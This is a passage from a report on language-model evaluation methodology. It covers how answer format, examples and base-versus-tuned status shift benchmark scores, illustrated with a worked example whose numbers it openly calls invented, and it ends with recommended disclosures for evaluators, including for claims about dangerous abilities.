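Evaluators may be able to compare base models with less compute by measuring perplexity on ordinary recent text before any extra training. This measure predicted the later rankings of base models well, with an average τ of 0.78, but the average was only 0.51 for instruction-tuned models.

*Leaderboard Incentives* adds a theoretical argument for equal training. It proves that, under mild conditions, equal training leads to a single equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing strategy alone, and that the resulting leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality. But a user who won't train the model should compare models as they are. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend direct testing to judge whether a model is ready for use.

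### A worked example with 2 billion parameters

Suppose an evaluator tests a base model with 2 billion parameters and its instruction-tuned version on 1,000 science questions, each with four options. All the numbers in this example are invented. In the first three formats, the evaluator compares probabilities, and in the last one, the model writes its reply.

| Format | Base model | Tuned model |
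|---|---|---|
| Cloze | 58% | 57% |
| Letters, no examples | 26% | 49% |
| Letters, five examples | 47% | 61% |
| Letter written in JSON, no examples | 3% | 38% |

The evaluator also finds that the base model gets 34% with cloze when it sees the answers without the questions, so the wording of the answers hints at which one is correct. But 58% is far above both that score and chance, so the evaluator can say that the base model knows some of the science, even though its letter score without examples is no better than guessing.

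The scores don't show that tuning taught the model science, because the cloze scores differ by only one point, well within sampling error. Without examples, tuning raised the letter score by 23 points, but five examples raised the base model's letter score by 21 without changing its parameters. Most of the gain from tuning therefore came from handling the format. With five examples, the tuned model is still 14 points ahead. It may be better at matching answers to letters or at comparing the options, and a test like Wiegreffe and colleagues' colour questions would help tell which.

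An evaluator whose program needs JSON will get a right answer from the tuned model 38% of the time. If a more lenient reading of the same replies gave 46%, a better program could recover 8 points, because those replies contained the right letter in a form the first program couldn't read. The difference between 49% and 38% doesn't measure the accuracy lost to JSON, since the 49% comes from probabilities and the 38% from written replies. To measure that loss, the model would also have to write its letter without JSON. Letting it answer first and format afterwards would show how much of any loss could be avoided.

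Suppose the questions measured a dangerous ability, and the developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that could score 60%. The tuned model seems safely below that threshold when it answers with letters and sees no examples, but it scores 61% with five examples. The base model's best score is 58%, but the developer can't rule out the ability there either, because the tuned model is the base model after further training. Anyone with the base model and enough data might also reach 61%.

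If a rival model with 2 billion parameters scores 56% with letters and no examples, it is the better choice for someone who will use it in exactly that way. But the rival doesn't necessarily know more science, because it may have had more practice with letters. To check, the evaluator could compare cloze scores, or train both models on the same questions first. Because both models are the same size, none of these comparisons can show whether demanding formats lower small models' scores more than large ones'.

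### What evaluators should disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge the claim and repeat the test. At a minimum, evaluators should disclose:

- the exact model and its size, and whether it is a base or a tuned version
- the claim they set out to test, and whether they chose the format before seeing any scores
- the full prompts, including the chat template, worked examples, sampling settings and length limit
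- how they scored the answers, including any correction for length or chance and the rule for finding an answer in a reply
- the score in every format they tried, with the number of questions and the margin of error
- the share of replies that were unreadable or unfinished
- every kind of elicitation they tried, including failures, with the data and computing time behind any further training

How an evaluator scores unfinished replies can change the result a lot. When Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5 27B reason at length before answering, it got 100% of the original problems right if unfinished replies were excluded, but 87% if they were counted as wrong.

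METR asks more of evaluators who claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. They should read every test attempt that fell short of the best result and describe why it failed. They should also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to make such an improvement.
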